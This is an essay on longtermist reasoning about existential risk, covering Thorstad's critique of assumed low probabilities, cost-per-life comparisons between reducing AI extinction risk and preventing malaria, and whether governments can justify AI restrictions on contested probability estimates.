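When a low probability is enough to justify a conclusion, people may assume that probability instead of arguing for it. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, accuses some longtermists of doing this. His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Longtermists need something like it because a species that faced a 20% risk of extinction every century would last only about five centuries on average, so preventing its extinction this century would save a fairly short future rather than millions of years.

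The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1% chance that it's true makes the expected value of the future enormous. Thorstad replies that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible, but he wouldn't give it a 1% probability, and probably wouldn't object to a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

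Thorstad argues that bold claims about the distant future should normally get tiny probabilities, because there are countless such claims and most of them contradict one another. The strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis combine several such claims: risk must be startlingly high today, fall within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth of its present level or less, and then stay that low for a million years or more. Anyone who assigns this combination a probability of 1% needs to argue for it. If a conclusion depends on three independent claims, each assigned 1% in this way, the probability that all three are true is only one in a million.

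In the comments, Yetter-Chappell said that Thorstad had misread him. He had been explaining how expected value works, and the 1% was an illustration for readers who already gave the hypothesis about that probability. Thorstad had called the hypothesis "probably false" in an earlier paper, which isn't enough to make the expected stakes low. Yetter-Chappell also thought the time of carols was far less credible. Another commenter thought the real dispute was about whether the probability was very low, and would probably side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000.

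Yetter-Chappell is right that a claim can be probably false and still matter a great deal. But this doesn't show that the time of perils has a probability of 1%, so Thorstad is still right to ask for an argument. The objection applies less to Nanda's case, which gives reasons for worrying about AI and doesn't rely on astronomical numbers of future people. Nanda told other commenters that the argument had to work only for probabilities such as 1% or 0.1%, and was much more sceptical of arguments that relied on a probability of one in ten billion. Nanda's argument is weak where it moves from a plausible story to a probability of at least 1%, a step Kirsten also objected to.

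### What it costs to save a life

Even if the risk is at least 1%, that doesn't show that reducing it is the best use of money. One commenter on Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the cost of saving one of them would be:

$100 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.001) = $12,500

If seven generations of the same size count, the cost falls to just under $1,800 per life. The commenter compared this with about $4,500 for preventing malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) says its grants to top charities have typically saved a life for $3,000 to $5,500, and *Giving What We Can's Malaria Consortium* profile gives about $5,000 for one such charity. Malaria prevention therefore saves roughly two to four times as many present lives per dollar, but preventing extinction saves more lives per dollar if all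 seven generations count.

The malaria figure rests on much better evidence. In GiveWell's example from Nigeria, $3,000 pays to protect 498 young children through a malaria season. Without the medicine, about 2.9 of these children and the older children around them would die that season. Studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of those deaths, or about 1.3. GiveWell lowers this to one life because its grant leads other donors to spend some of their money elsewhere. That adjustment involves a good deal of judgement, but researchers can measure most of the other quantities.

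The commenter assumed that spending $100 billion would reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. Another commenter's best estimate was that the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, or less than $1,250 per present life saved. At that price, reducing extinction risk is more cost-effective than malaria prevention even for someone who gives future people no weight.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the forum user elifland's reply to Nanda and others, gets an even lower figure. It takes Ord's 10% risk for AI and assumes that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk, which gives $375 per present life. The first commenter's price for the same 0.1-point reduction was 33 times as high. One reply suggested that later donations achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars, and applying that to the $375 gives $3,750 to $37,500. Elifland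 thought the figures were too rough to show that existential risk should come first if only present people count.

Elifland also estimated that about $450 spent on animal welfare does as much good as saving a human life. One commenter thought this estimate gave chickens far too little weight, and that animal welfare work could plausibly be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as reducing existential risk if future people don't count. So people who agree about the risk from AI can still disagree about which problem comes first because they disagree about how much animals matter morally.

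### When future people decide the matter

The size of the risk affects how much a given sum can reduce it. Suppose that $100 billion removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, however large that risk is. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, the money reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, the figure in the first commenter's calculation. If the risk is 0.1%, which is close to what the sceptics in the 2023 study believed, the reduction is a hundred times smaller.

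| Risk of extinction | Reduction from $100 billion | Cost per present life | Cost if seven generations count | Generations needed to match malaria prevention at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 points | $12,500 | $1,800 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.01 points | $125,000 | $18,000 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 points | $1.25 million | $179,000 | 250 |

If the risk is 10%, caring about one's grandchildren's generation is nearly enough to make preventing extinction a better cause than preventing malaria. If the risk is 0.1%, a person has to give equal weight to 250 generations, or more than 6,000 years of future people, to reach the same conclusion. They also have to accept that it is a loss if those people never exist, which many people doubt. Someone who gave full weight to the next 100 generations and none to later ones would still choose malaria prevention at a risk of 0.1%.

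Whether the empirical or the moral disagreement matters therefore depends on what the two people agree on. If they both care only about people alive today, and $10 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, the one who puts the risk at 10% should fund AI safety and the one who puts it at 0.1% should fund malaria prevention. Their dispute is about the probability, as Nanda would expect. If they both give equal weight to thousands of future generations, they should both fund AI safety, and the difference between their estimates hardly matters. If they agree that the risk is 0.1%, their moral views can decide what each should fund. As the probability falls, the case for acting relies more on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous future, the kind of argument Thorstad distrusts.

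Nanda partly anticipated this in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, which notes that the moral claims "may be much more important" for people who reject its probabilities. So the premise that disputes are mainly about probabilities holds best among people who already think the risk is high and cheap to reduce, and much of the dispute is about whether they are right.

The same can happen with proposals to slow AI down. A later commenter on Nanda's post imagined that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that a ten-year pause would halve it, and that AI-driven medicine would otherwise have prevented all of the roughly 68 million deaths a year. The pause would then lead to 680 million preventable deaths, about 8.3% of everyone alive, while lowering each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. On these assumptions, a pause helps present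 people only if the risk without it is above about 17%. Someone who estimates that risk at 20% could support a pause for their own generation's sake, while someone who estimates it at 2% would also have to care about future people.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death for a decade is very generous. If it prevented a quarter of them, the pause would benefit present people on balance at any risk above about 4%. Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to people who aren't longtermists, but doubted that many people care only about those now alive. Most would also want humanity to continue for the sake of their grandchildren or their legacy, even if they don't accept that all future people matter equally.

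### What a government can justify

Donors can act on their own estimates and values, but a government imposes its decisions on people who share neither. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that this makes the estimates much harder for governments to use. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, some people will lose much more than others. They are entitled to an explanation, and a forecast of 10% risk is not an adequate one if the forecasters can't explain how they reached it.

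Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, who have to defend their estimates against the charge that they are too high. Their opponents don't have to show that low estimates are right, because they aren't asking to limit anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even estimates of 1% and 0.01% can lead to drastically different policies once a government multiplies them by billions of lives.

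Several readers replied that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for rejecting restrictions as well as for imposing them. Suppose a restriction would cost the United States $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If the government values each of 330 million American lives at $7 million, the restriction is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about 0.02%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no one has stated an estimate. Citizens who might die could reasonably ask the government to justify that assumption too.

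This reply works against governments that decide by weighing costs and benefits, but a government can have other reasons not to act. A jury can acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty, because the law sets a high standard of proof for taking away someone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor could defend a similar rule for AI policy. But the standard in criminal trials reflects the judgement that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. It is much less obvious that needlessly restricting AI would be worse than allowing a catastrophe, so the rule for AI would need its own moral defence.

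Governments can avoid some of this dispute by choosing policies that do well across a wide range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. Shulman and Thornley argue that because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. They think their proposed measures would cost less and achieve more. The same measures would also make an extinction-level pandemic less likely, but governments can justify them without estimating that probability.

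One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that policies should also do well if the risk is high. That is harder, because a policy modest enough to be worthwhile at negligible risk may do far too little at 20%. Safety research and outside testing of AI systems could be worthwhile at almost any estimate. But whether a long pause is worthwhile depends on the estimate, so a government considering one has to decide roughly how large the risk is.

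If governments have to justify controversial probabilities to their citizens, they should have to justify controversial moral premises too. Shulman and Thornley accept this for longtermism. Many people reject the premise that the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and a government that acted on this premise might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, and that there are moral objections to imposing one. They think longtermists should persuade their fellow citizens first, and governments should spend only as much on the distant future as citizens are willing to pay.

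The alternative, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, also has moral premises. Anyone using it has to put a price on a life, decide whether foreigners count, and choose how much to discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death a century from now is worth about a nineteenth as much as preventing one today, and at 7% it is worth less than an eight-hundredth. Reasonable people can reject either rate. But the premise that a government should protect its living citizens from being killed is among the least controversial in morality. A government that relies on it, as Nanda's argument largely does, has much less to justify morally than one that relies on the value of the far future, though it still has to explain why it thinks the risk is at least 1%.
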